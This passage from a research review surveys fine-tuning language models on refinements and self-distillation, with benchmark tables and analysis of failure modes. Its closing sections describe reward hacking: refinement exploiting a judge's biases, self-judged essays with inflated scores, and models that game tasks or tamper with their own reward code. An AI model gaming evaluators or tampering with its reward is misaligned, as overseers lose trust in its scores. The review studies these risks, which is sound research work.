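4. They fine-tune the model on about 6,000 such examples. The loss is −log π(y₁ | x, y₀, s) − log π(y₀, s, y₁ | x), where s is the added sentence.

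The first loss term trains the model to revise, and the second trains it to write the draft, the feedback sentence and the revision in one go, which makes its answers very long. The second phase of training shortens them. A frozen copy of the model acts as the reviser. It reads each new draft together with the feedback sentence that marks it as right or wrong, then recomputes the probability of each token in the draft. The student trains towards those probabilities, as in SDPO.

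He and colleagues tested two models on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| First phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

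Most of the improvement came from the first phase, which is ordinary SFT on successful revisions together with the failed drafts. The second phase added between one and three points and shortened the answers by at least half. The first phase also improved revision. Telling Qwen3-4B whether its answer was right and asking it to revise raised its score on the 2024 AIME by 1.1 points before training and by 5.0 points after the first phase.

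### What the self-teacher should read

The self-teacher can only pass on what its prompt contains, so the choice of feedback matters a great deal. Hübotter and colleagues compared several kinds on LiveCodeBench. After 60 training steps, the student scored 39.9% when the self-teacher's prompt included only the results of running the program, 42.6% when it included only a successful attempt by the same model, and 48.3% when it included both. Adding the original draft to the prompt reduced this to 44.5%. The self-teacher then stuck too closely to the draft, and the programs it wrote gave the same test output as the draft in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without the draft in the prompt. Self-Distillation Zero also includes the draft in the prompt, but only after training the model to depart from wrong drafts.

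A related method, OPSD, shows the self-teacher a reference solution. This is not strictly training on refinements, because the solution contains no information about the draft. But the loss works the same way, and most research on how self-distillation fails has studied OPSD.

A self-teacher that reads a reference solution will lower the probability of good tokens when the student solves the problem correctly but uses a different method or notation. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tried to avoid this by replacing the reference solution with a critique that follows the student's own steps. A larger model wrote the critique, copying each correct step word for word and rewriting only the wrong ones, while staying as close as possible to the student's reasoning.

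The student, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, averaged 35.8% on new mathematics problems after training with these critiques, compared with 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The token advantages fit the explanation, since reference solutions produced slightly negative advantages throughout a correct answer, while the critiques produced positive ones for correct steps and a sharp drop near an error. The copying was essential, because when the critique merely stated that a step was correct, the self-teacher still lowered the probability of that step's tokens.

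The experiment used only 282 training problems and 30 test problems. Each test problem counts for 3.3 points, so the critiques' 5.3-point lead over reference solutions is uncertain. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. The critic had read the reference solution as well as the draft.

The 16-point lead over GRPO may instead come from a difference in thinking mode, which sets whether Qwen3 reasons at length before answering or replies directly. Kara and Ersoy followed the OPSD recipe of turning this mode on for the self-teacher and off for the student. Adhinarta and colleagues found that this difference explains much more of OPSD's reported gains than the reference solution does, and that the solution barely changed the self-teacher's probabilities. The comparison between critiques and reference solutions is fairer because both used the same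 thinking-mode settings.

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) propose as a general rule that extra information helps only if the student could work it out when answering alone. By this rule, a bare final answer is the worst information to show, and hints, plans and critiques of particular errors are better. They cite an experiment in which showing the final answer gave 59.5% on a set of exam questions, showing nothing gave 63.0% and showing step-by-step hints gave 71.3%. However, that experiment used a stronger model as the teacher, and Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking. Nobody has compared all these kinds of information in one self-distillation experiment.

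### Learning from users' replies

A user's next message is often feedback on the last answer, but it need not contain a better version, unlike the edited texts that Misra and colleagues studied. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to such messages in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In one example, the user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With the complaint in the prompt, the self-teacher gives lower probabilities to the unnecessary words in the first answer.

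The self-teacher's prompt describes the reply as a future message and tells the model to use it to guide the answer. This wording keeps the model from merely guessing what came before the complaint, which would make the wordy answer more probable because wordy answers attract this sort of complaint.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 replies. These came from WildFeedback, a collection selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. The table shows the change on each benchmark in percentage points. AlpacaEval compares answers to general requests, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. ArenaHard has separate parts for hard technical prompts and creative writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

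| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, technical | ArenaHard, creative | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B after SFT | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B after DPO | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unselected conversations | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

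Most of the changes are small and the published table has no error bars, so only the larger ones mean much individually. The overall direction is still encouraging for such messy data. The model did not improve by copying the answers in the conversations. SFT on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had written them. Because the replies were about another model's drafts, the training was also not strictly on-policy, and the trained model had to learn what it should have done in that model's place.

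A user's reply had little effect when it was unrelated to the model's answer. For example, when a user asked for an email and then asked a multiplication question, the advantages on the email were close to zero.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. Another model simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference was reversed, the model adapted to the new preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method does not distinguish helpful corrections from harmful ones.

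They also offer a theoretical reason for expecting the method to serve users. Under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model responds to a reply o in its prompt,

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is the user's hidden reward for the answer y and Z is a normalising term. Training on the advantage then implicitly increases what the user values. Real users are much less orderly. They may complain about a correct answer, change their minds or leave without replying, and the model may misread them. The formula is better understood as a description of when the method would work than as evidence that it does.

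### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Robert and Qader's central concern is a failure they call collapse, in which the model can produce fewer and fewer different lines of reasoning. Collapse can go unnoticed if only ordinary accuracy is measured. They describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its rarer solutions.

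One cause of this narrowing is the choice of example for the self-teacher. Suppose eight of a model's ten correct solutions to a problem use algebra and two use geometry. A solution picked at random will usually be algebraic, and a self-teacher given that solution will lower the probability of geometric steps, making geometry even rarer in the next round. Adhinarta and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in programs, where SDPO left the model with fewer distinct solutions per training problem than GRPO did.

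Training a model towards its own answers doesn't always make them less varied. In Self-Distillation Zero, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose substantially. The reviser is given only the draft and whether it was right, with no example solution, which may be why it doesn't favour the most common method.

### Harm to reasoning models

A self-teacher that has read the solution has no reason to hesitate. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how such help changes what a model writes. The researchers gave a reasoning model with 7 billion weights varying amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps".

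| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers from either the first row or the last. Training on answers written without help left its 2024 AIME score roughly unchanged, going from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with the full solution in view cut it to 20.2%, even though all of them were correct. Written refinements carry a similar risk, because a reviser that knows the answer can write a text that is correct in every line but leaves out the searching and checking that the model needs when it works alone.

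SDPO caused similar damage. When the self-teacher was given the full solution, the model's AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO improved it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solution reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Robert and Qader cite another study in which self-distillation lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17%, although the same kind of information helped models that don't reason at length.

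The experiment with 800 answers changed their length as well as their expressions of doubt, so it can't show which mattered more. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the effect of removing doubt more directly, by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. A model with 32 billion weights fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has only 30 questions, but the model got 11 fewer right.

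Hübotter and colleagues had seen the shorter reasoning as a benefit. In one chemistry example, a model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, reasoned in circles for 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong answer, while one trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. Kim, Luo and colleagues suggest that both observations are correct. If the training and test questions are very similar, a model can learn to reach the answer directly, and reconsidering is unnecessary. On varied or unfamiliar problems, the model often writes "wait" when it detects a mistake.

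### Relying on a solution that isn't there

One failure is that the model refers to a solution it has never received. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used OPSD to train a model that handles both images and text. When they tested it with no reference solution in its prompt, it wrote that "the reference solution says" the answer was no, and then that its own calculation might be wrong. Such references became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy on new problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

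Yang and colleagues explain this with a decomposition of the loss. Let R be the reference solution, Yₜ the next token and L* the divergence between the student and the self-teacher's average over all the reference solutions it might have read. Then

L = L* + I(Yₜ; R | x, hₜ).

The last term is the mutual information between the token and the solution, which measures how much the self-teacher's choice of token depends on the solution it was given. Suppose a problem has two equally likely reference solutions, one starting with algebra and one with geometry, and the self-teacher gives 90% probability to the method in the solution it was given. The student isn't given the solution, so its best option is 50% for each method. L* is then zero, but the loss is still 0.37 whichever solution the self-teacher was given.

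The student can get below this limit only by memorising which solution belongs to which problem, which is possible because each training problem comes with a single reference solution. Memorising lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new problems. Yang and colleagues argue that the model mostly learns the useful average early in training, and that once it has done so, it mainly learns to reproduce each particular solution.

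The decomposition is sound for a fixed self-teacher, but the account of what happens during further training is less certain. The pulls towards particular solutions cancel out on average, and the theory doesn't show that they must add up to memorisation. The measurements do fit that account, because the divergence between student and self-teacher soon stopped falling, whereas it fell steadily when the teacher was a separate, stronger model with no extra information. The odd phrases probably also have a simpler cause, since a self-teacher with a reference solution in its prompt will give more probability to text that mentions one.

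Their remedy, called RLSD, lets the reward decide the direction of each update and the self-teacher only its size. If an answer is correct, its advantage A is positive and training reinforces every token, with more weight on those that the self-teacher favours. If it is wrong, training penalises every token, with more weight on those that the self-teacher disfavours. Each token's weight is

w = (self-teacher's probability / student's probability)^sign(A),

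limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. The student no longer moves towards the self-teacher's distribution, so this is reinforcement learning with finer credit for each token, and it falls outside the definition of training on refinements.

On five tests that combine images and reasoning, RLSD averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% for the untrained model. The improvement over GRPO is surprisingly large given how little the method changes. At the start of training, RLSD mixes the self-teacher's token weights equally with GRPO's uniform ones, so no token's advantage differs from GRPO's by more than 10%. The self-teacher's share then shrinks to zero over the first 50 steps, and the remaining 150 steps are ordinary GRPO.

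## Refinements compared with standard supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues found that a model learned more from fine-tuning on refinements than on reference solutions to the same exercises, although both sets of programs were correct. This may be because refinements are closer to what the model already writes, because they correct errors it makes, because a filter removed the bad ones, or because they are better answers.

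The most useful test of these explanations comes from mathematics. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) collected wrong answers from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the faulty steps and left the rest in the model's own words. Lin and Han discarded an edited answer if its result was still wrong or if more than 60% of it was new. They compared SFT on these refinements with SFT on answers Gemini wrote from scratch, and with SFT on correct answers the model had sampled itself. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on the instruction-following test IFEval.

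| Training answers | Qwen3, mathematics | Qwen3, IFEval | Llama, mathematics | Llama, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% | 18.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini's own answers | 41.0% | 79.6% | 18.0% | 62.1% |
| The model's own correct answers | 47.3% | 81.5% | 18.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini's edits of the model's wrong answers | 50.5% | 80.0% | 19.9% | 68.6% |

Qwen3 got worse at mathematics when trained on Gemini's own answers but improved when trained on Gemini's edits. Gemini produced both, and all three training sets contained only answers with the correct result, so neither quality nor filtering can easily explain the difference. The Reddit summaries are also evidence against quality as the explanation, because training on the annotators' better summaries did not produce a better model.

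Filtering also had only a small effect in a direct test. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator by self-distillation. A critic lists the faults in a picture, and another model rewrites the prompt to prevent them. The self-teacher receives the rewritten prompt, while the student receives the original. In one version, the generator also draws a new picture from the rewritten prompt, and the example enters the training set only if the critic accepts that picture. On GenEval2, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt specified, the score rose from about 13 to 39.4 out of 100 with this check and to 37.9 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the version without the check was ahead at some points during training.

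### Closeness to the model's own writing

A model trained on demonstrations learns to continue text written by others, but in use it has to continue its own. Song and Zheng cite a classic result on how errors can accumulate because of this difference. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and after its first mistake is so far from its training data that it gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then about εT²/2 for small ε, compared with εT for a model that recovers immediately. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, that is about 50 wrong tokens instead of 0.1.

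A refinement keeps much of the model's draft, so more of the training text is text the model would write itself. The benefit is partial because the refinement removes the mistake, so the model gets no practice in recovering from it.

Closeness may also reduce forgetting, the loss of older abilities during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) identifies text with a high loss under the starting model as the main cause of forgetting. *InstructReplay* (2026), which concerns teaching models new facts, reports that standard fine-tuning lowered their scores by at least 28 points on every general test that required written answers. On one collection of documents, the best of the alternatives it compared with its own method was having the starting model rewrite the reference answers before fine-tuning. This rewriting doesn't involve looking for errors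 in a draft, so closeness can apparently help by itself.

But the text closest to a model's usual output is not the most useful for training. Qwen3's own correct answers are closer to its usual output than any edited answer, and they raised its mathematics score by only 0.5 points. *InfoSFT* (2026) finds the best balance between learning and forgetting by giving the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns moderate probability. Similarly, a good refinement probably keeps most of the text familiar and makes a few informative changes.

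Closeness did not prevent forgetting either. SFT on the edited answers lowered Qwen3's IFEval score almost as much as SFT on Gemini's own answers did. Lin and Han then kept the edited answers and changed the loss to

−log σ(τ log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)]),

where π₀ is the starting model. The updates now shrink as the refinement becomes more probable than it was at the start. IFEval recovered to 83.7%, but the mathematics score fell to 45.3%, which is below the untrained model's.

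### The conflict between the 2023 studies

Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of the programs in their training data under the original model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. The distributions for refinements and reference solutions looked similar, but more of the reference solutions had a perplexity of 100 or above. They inferred that training on refinements requires smaller changes to the weights, though they did not measure those changes.

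Scheurer and colleagues expected the same for summaries but found the opposite. The table shows GPT-3's loss on each kind of summary before fine-tuning, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original GPT-3.

| Training summaries | Loss before training | KL(trained, GPT-3) | KL(GPT-3, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Refinements | 1.37 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
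| Human summaries | 1.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

GPT-3 found the refinements easier to predict than the human summaries, with a perplexity of 3.9 against 5.0. Yet training on refinements moved it furthest. (The paper's text says that human summaries came second on KL divergence, but the figures in its appendix put them last.)

The two findings are compatible, because the loss before training measures how far the targets are from the model, while the KL divergence measures how far training moved it. A model can move a long way towards nearby targets if they all pull it in the same direction. One model wrote all the refinements, so they probably share a style. The annotators were 31 people with different habits, and pulls towards different styles partly cancel out. In line with this, the model trained on refinements predicted new refinements much better than the model trained on human summaries predicted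 new human summaries. The drafts also fit this explanation, since they had the lowest loss but still moved GPT-3 further than the human summaries did.

The researchers measured KL divergence on 64-token texts that the models generated without a prompt, so the figures describe changes in the models' general output rather than in their summaries. Either could change a great deal while the other changed very little.

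### Correcting the model's own errors

Qwen3 improved more when trained on Gemini's edits than on its own correct answers, which suggests that it helps to train on problems the model gets wrong. This doesn't show that the correction has to address the draft's particular error. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing that by comparing critiques of actual pictures with a standard prompt enhancer, which rewrites prompts without access to any picture. After 150 updates, the model trained with critiques had risen from about 13 to 39.4, and the one trained with the enhancer had risen from about 13 to 32.4, so general rewriting produced nearly three quarters of the improvement. This was again a single run of self-distillation, and lack of access to the pictures wasn't the only difference between the enhancer and the critique system.

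SFT also makes poor use of the information about errors. Lin and Han noticed that training on the edited answers made the original wrong answers more probable as well. Suppose the draft and the refinement share an opening p, after which the refinement continues with s₁. Then

log π(y₁ | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(s₁ | x, p).

Raising the first term helps the wrong answer as much as the right one. Lin and Han's full method, which also trains the model to make the draft less probable, raised Qwen3's mathematics score to 52.1% and its IFEval score to 84.8%. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study of highlighted passages, refinements similarly helped only when training included the drafts.

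### Learning new skills with ReDraft

Refinements should be particularly useful for skills that a model lacks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) with two models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The tasks were counting objects, reading analogue clocks and ordering four shuffled pieces of a picture. Before training, the models counted correctly about half of the time but scored at most 5.25% on the other two tasks. Random guessing would score about 4% on the ordering task.

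The method, ReDraft, works like this:

1. GPT-5.5 writes an expert answer to each training question.
2. The model being trained writes a draft. If a checker finds the result correct, the draft goes into the training set unchanged.
3. If the draft is wrong, the same model revises it with the expert answer in view, keeping whatever is valid.
4. The checker accepts or rejects the revision.
5. SFT trains the model on the questions and the accepted answers.

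The table compares ReDraft with SFT on the expert answers and with OPSD, in which the self-teacher reads the expert answer. Gains are on the new task, and losses are the average drop across eight tests of older abilities. Both are in percentage points.

| Method | Gain, all tasks | Loss, all tasks | Gain, clocks and jigsaws | Loss, clocks and jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDraft | 56.9 | 1.5 | 79.4 | 2.2 |
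| SFT | 52.9 | 16.6 | 73.8 | 7.8 |
| OPSD | 19.3 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ReDraft caused one-eleventh as much forgetting as SFT. Most of that difference comes from the counting task. Judging by the averages, SFT on counting lowered the models' scores on older abilities by about 34 points and raised their counting scores by only 11. On clocks and jigsaws, SFT still caused three to four times as much forgetting as ReDraft.

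Such a large loss for such a small gain suggests that the learning rate, which was the same for every method, was too high for SFT. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT on a tool-use task scored 1.0 points lower on the new task but kept 9.3 more points on older abilities. They also compared SFT with a self-distillation method in which the self-teacher reads a demonstration, tuning both methods for new and old abilities together. SFT did about as well as self-distillation on science questions and tool use, but worse on US bar exam questions, where it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

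Retuning SFT to reduce forgetting may not always work. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that simply lowering the learning rate loses too much accuracy on the new task. Still, ReDraft's advantage in limiting forgetting might be smaller against well-tuned SFT.

ReDraft's advantage over methods that rely on the model's own successes is clearer. SFT on correct samples alone, also called rejection sampling, was practical only for counting, where it added 1.0 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger, compared with 12.8 and 11.4 for ReDraft. Even after 70% more training steps, OPSD gained an average of 23.4 points, still far behind ReDraft. However, the researchers switched off the original OPSD's limit on the influence of individual tokens, so the method was not tested at its best.

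The study also measured what Chen and colleagues had only inferred. For the smaller model, median perplexity was 1.30 for drafts, 1.62 for refinements and 5.33 for expert answers. Across all the experiments, ReDraft changed the weights 14% less than SFT did. The inference therefore holds here, but the size of the weight change is probably not what preserves older abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight change and found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

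A major limitation is that the revision instruction stated the correct answer, so a model could insert it and adjust the reasoning to fit. When the instruction left out the answer, the model with 3 billion weights successfully revised only 0.6% of its wrong clock readings and 2.5% of its wrong jigsaw answers, while a model with 32 billion weights successfully revised 99.5% and 96.8%. Even a model with 72 billion weights read only 0.9% of the clocks correctly on its first attempt, so the larger models' success at revision did not come from being good at the tasks.

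A stronger model can do the revising instead. When GPT-5.5 edited the 3-billion-parameter model's drafts, training on the edits gave 85.8% on clocks and 79.3% on jigsaws, compared with 76.4% and 72.5% from training on GPT-5.5's own answers. This agrees with Lin and Han's result in mathematics. The benefit for older abilities was much smaller, at 0.7 points after training on clocks and 2.1 after training on jigsaws.

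### A failure with images

Wu and colleagues also tried ordinary SFT on refinements, and it made their image generator worse. They took pictures the generator had drawn from rewritten prompts, kept those the critic accepted, and trained the generator to produce them from the original prompts. On 100 test prompts, the share of pictures that met every requirement fell from 28% to 11% after 50 updates. In a separate run with three times the learning rate, it fell to 3% after 20 updates. With self-distillation, the share rose from 28% to 34% after 50 updates, although with so few prompts that rise could be chance.

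This result is hard to reconcile with most of the explanations above. The pictures came from the model itself, addressed its actual failures and had passed a check, yet training on them seriously damaged the model. Wu and colleagues suspect that SFT needs better-chosen prompts and stronger safeguards against drifting from the starting model. The model declined faster at the higher of the two learning rates they report, which suggests that a rate below both might have worked. Image generators learn by removing noise from pictures instead of predicting tokens, so the failure may not carry over to text. Wu and colleagues did not try SFT on demonstrations, which might have failed as well.

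### Results by task

The table gives the most informative comparison for each kind of task. The first four rows come from Scheurer et al., Chen et al., Lin and Han, and Zhang et al. The tool-use row comes from Joshi et al.

| Task | Feedback | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human comments | Refinements and human summaries, 5,000 of each | Refinements ahead by 2.4 and 0.6 points in two rankings, effectively a tie |
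| Code | Human comments and tests | Refinements and reference solutions for the same 78 exercises | 36% and 22% |
| Mathematics | Known answers | Gemini's edits and Gemini's own answers, Qwen3 | 50.5% and 41.0% |
| Clocks and jigsaws | Known answers | GPT-5.5's edits and GPT-5.5's own answers, 3-billion model | 85.8% and 76.4% on clocks, 79.3% and 72.5% on jigsaws |
| Harmlessness | Written principles | Constitutional AI's revisions and the model that wrote the drafts | Less harmful but also less helpful |
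| Tool use | Demonstrations | Self-distillation and well-tuned SFT | Both gained 28.5 points |
| Instruction following | Users' replies | Self-distillation and no training | Self-distillation ahead by 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval |
| Open-ended writing | Highlighted passages | SFT on rewritten answers and no training | Rewritten answers behind by 6 Elo points |

Only the first four rows compare refinements with demonstrations. The others don't show which would work better.

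Refinements clearly outperformed standard supervised fine-tuning in code, mathematics and the visual tasks. In all three, the reviser could use the feedback, either because it was a strong model or because the researchers had trained it to revise. The results were also easy to check, with tests or known answers, and the drafts were close enough to a correct answer to repair. Chen and colleagues' annotators chose programs that looked easy to fix, and Lin and Han discarded heavily rewritten answers. When Lin and Han removed the limit on rewriting but kept the number of examples the same, the mathematics score from their full method fell from 52.1% to 50.2%.

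Summarization met these conditions less well, because the reviser often missed the annotator's main complaint and the evaluator was a weak judge of quality. Four comparisons can't establish a general rule, and the failure with images shows that at least roughly meeting the conditions does not guarantee a gain.

### Costs and unequal comparisons

Refinements usually cost more to prepare than demonstrations written by a model. ReDraft needs the same expert answers as SFT, plus a draft for every question, a revision for every failure and an automatic checker. It is much cheaper than rejection sampling on hard problems, though. If a share Z of drafts is correct, each correct answer takes 1/Z samples on average, or 100 samples at Z = 1%. If the reviser also repairs a share r of the failures, the share of drafts that lead to a training answer rises to

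Z + (1 − Z)r.

ReDraft's repair rates on clocks and jigsaws were above 56%. At Z = 1% and r = 56%, each training answer takes fewer than two drafts and two revisions.

Human feedback is the most expensive kind. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 collecting data and judgements for their summaries. Tuning SFT properly may be the cheapest improvement. Joshi and colleagues searched for good settings with four training runs per task instead of 21, and matched the results of the full search on two of three tasks.

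None of the four comparisons with demonstrations gave SFT extra compute to match the compute used to make the refinements. The amounts of data also differed in some cases. Chen and colleagues used the same 78 exercises for both methods, but their reviser had also learned from human corrections to other exercises. Zhang and colleagues trained SFT on all the expert answers and ReDraft only on answers that passed the check. Lin and Han used 2,000 examples of each kind, but trained with their full method instead of SFT. Training on Gemini's edits gave 49.0% in mathematics, compared with 44.1% for training on Gemini's own answers.

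Several of the tests were small. The code result comes from 100 exercises, and the tool-use result from 97 questions that the researchers also used to choose their settings. Three of Lin and Han's six mathematics tests contain 100 problems in total. Their result is firmer than these small tests suggest, because for Qwen3 the edits beat Gemini's own answers on all six tests, including by 84.8% to 78.2% on one with 500 problems.

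## How refinement can teach a model to exploit its evaluator

Refinements beat demonstrations most clearly on tasks where tests or known answers could catch a bad revision. Many evaluators are less reliable. Repeatedly revising outputs to raise their scores can produce some that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them. Fine-tuning on those outputs then teaches the model to produce similar ones on its first attempt.

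### Search, then fine-tuning

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score from a judge model as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the answer's true quality, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. A reviser can raise J by improving the answer or by playing to the bias, and it doesn't need to know which of the two it is doing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that simply keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate probability on an evaluator's mistakes.

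Exploits make up a larger share of accepted answers on hard problems. Suppose an attempt succeeds honestly with probability s and exploits the evaluator with probability h, and the evaluator accepts both. Exploits then make up h/(s + h) of the accepted answers. If h is 0.2%, they make up about 1% of the training set when s is 20%, but half of it when s is also 0.2%. Refinements are most useful on problems that the model can't yet solve, where s is low. A good comment raises s. A low score without a comment may raise h instead, because it shows only that the last approach didn't work.

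An exploit found during one revision affects only that answer, but fine-tuning on that answer can make the same behaviour available on every later prompt. The training pair leaves out the draft and the feedback, so someone reading the data can't see that the answer came from a search.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from automatic checks. It shows that even a complete log of prompts, answers, scores and gradients is not enough to tell correct answers from exploits that the checker accepts, because the log would be the same whichever accepted answers were correct. Detecting the exploits requires information from outside the evaluator.

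### Essays that impressed only their judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied the search without any training. The study used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. Both used a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people then graded each version with the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same series.

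With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than the humans did. Human scores fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

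The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on how many previous rounds the judge and author could each see, which was either one or three. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although with so few essays the study could have missed a small one. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way.

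Their control experiment points to a somewhat different explanation, that the judge's scores became inflated because it scored the essays in a conversation full of its own earlier advice. When they gave the GPT-3.5 essays to a fresh copy of the judge without that history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A trainer can avoid this inflation fairly easily by having a fresh copy score each refinement, much as Hu and colleagues did.

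### Learning from low rewards

McKee-Reid and colleagues tested both the search and the fine-tuning. They used five tasks in which a model can earn a high reward only by gaming the task. The gaming ranges in severity from agreeing with the user's opinions to reward tampering, in which the model alters the code that calculates its own reward. After a low reward, the model reflected on its attempt and tried again.

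On one of the harder tasks, gpt-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of these sequences, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts. For the larger models, the rate rose from just above 0% to as much as 97%. Stronger models found the gaming strategy more often and after fewer reflections, whereas in the essay study the problem was smaller with the stronger model. The results may differ because a more capable model is less likely to overrate a mediocre essay when it acts as the judge, but is also better at finding unintended ways to earn a reward.

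For the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained gpt-4o-mini on four of the tasks in turn and used reward tampering only as a test. They compared expert iteration with and without reflection, giving both the same budget of generated tokens. The table shows how many successful attempts each method found to train on in each of three runs.

| Training task | Ordinary expert iteration | With reflection |
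|---|---|---|
| First | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Second | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Third | too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Fourth | stopped, stopped, 342 | 78, 144, stopped |

As the search explanation predicts, single attempts were more efficient on the first task, where gaming is easy to find, while reflection helped on the third, where two of the three ordinary runs found fewer than the ten examples needed to continue.

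The researchers then tested the trained models on single attempts, without reflection. Models trained on the later attempts tampered with their reward in two of the three runs, though very rarely, while models from ordinary expert iteration never did. This comparison is weak because only one ordinary run completed all four training tasks, compared with two runs that used reflection.

The tasks are also unusual because honest work never earns the reward, so every training example was a case of gaming. Such cases would probably be a small minority in a realistic dataset. McKee-Reid and colleagues add that the model's written reasoning was often not coherently deceptive, and that the model sometimes tried to finish the work it was supposed to have done.

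### Judges that accept plausible mistakes

Newer models can exploit evaluators too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answer primary-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to make accepted answers more probable than rejected ones. No answer is a revision of another, so this isn't training on refinements, but developers often use the same kind of judge to select refinements.

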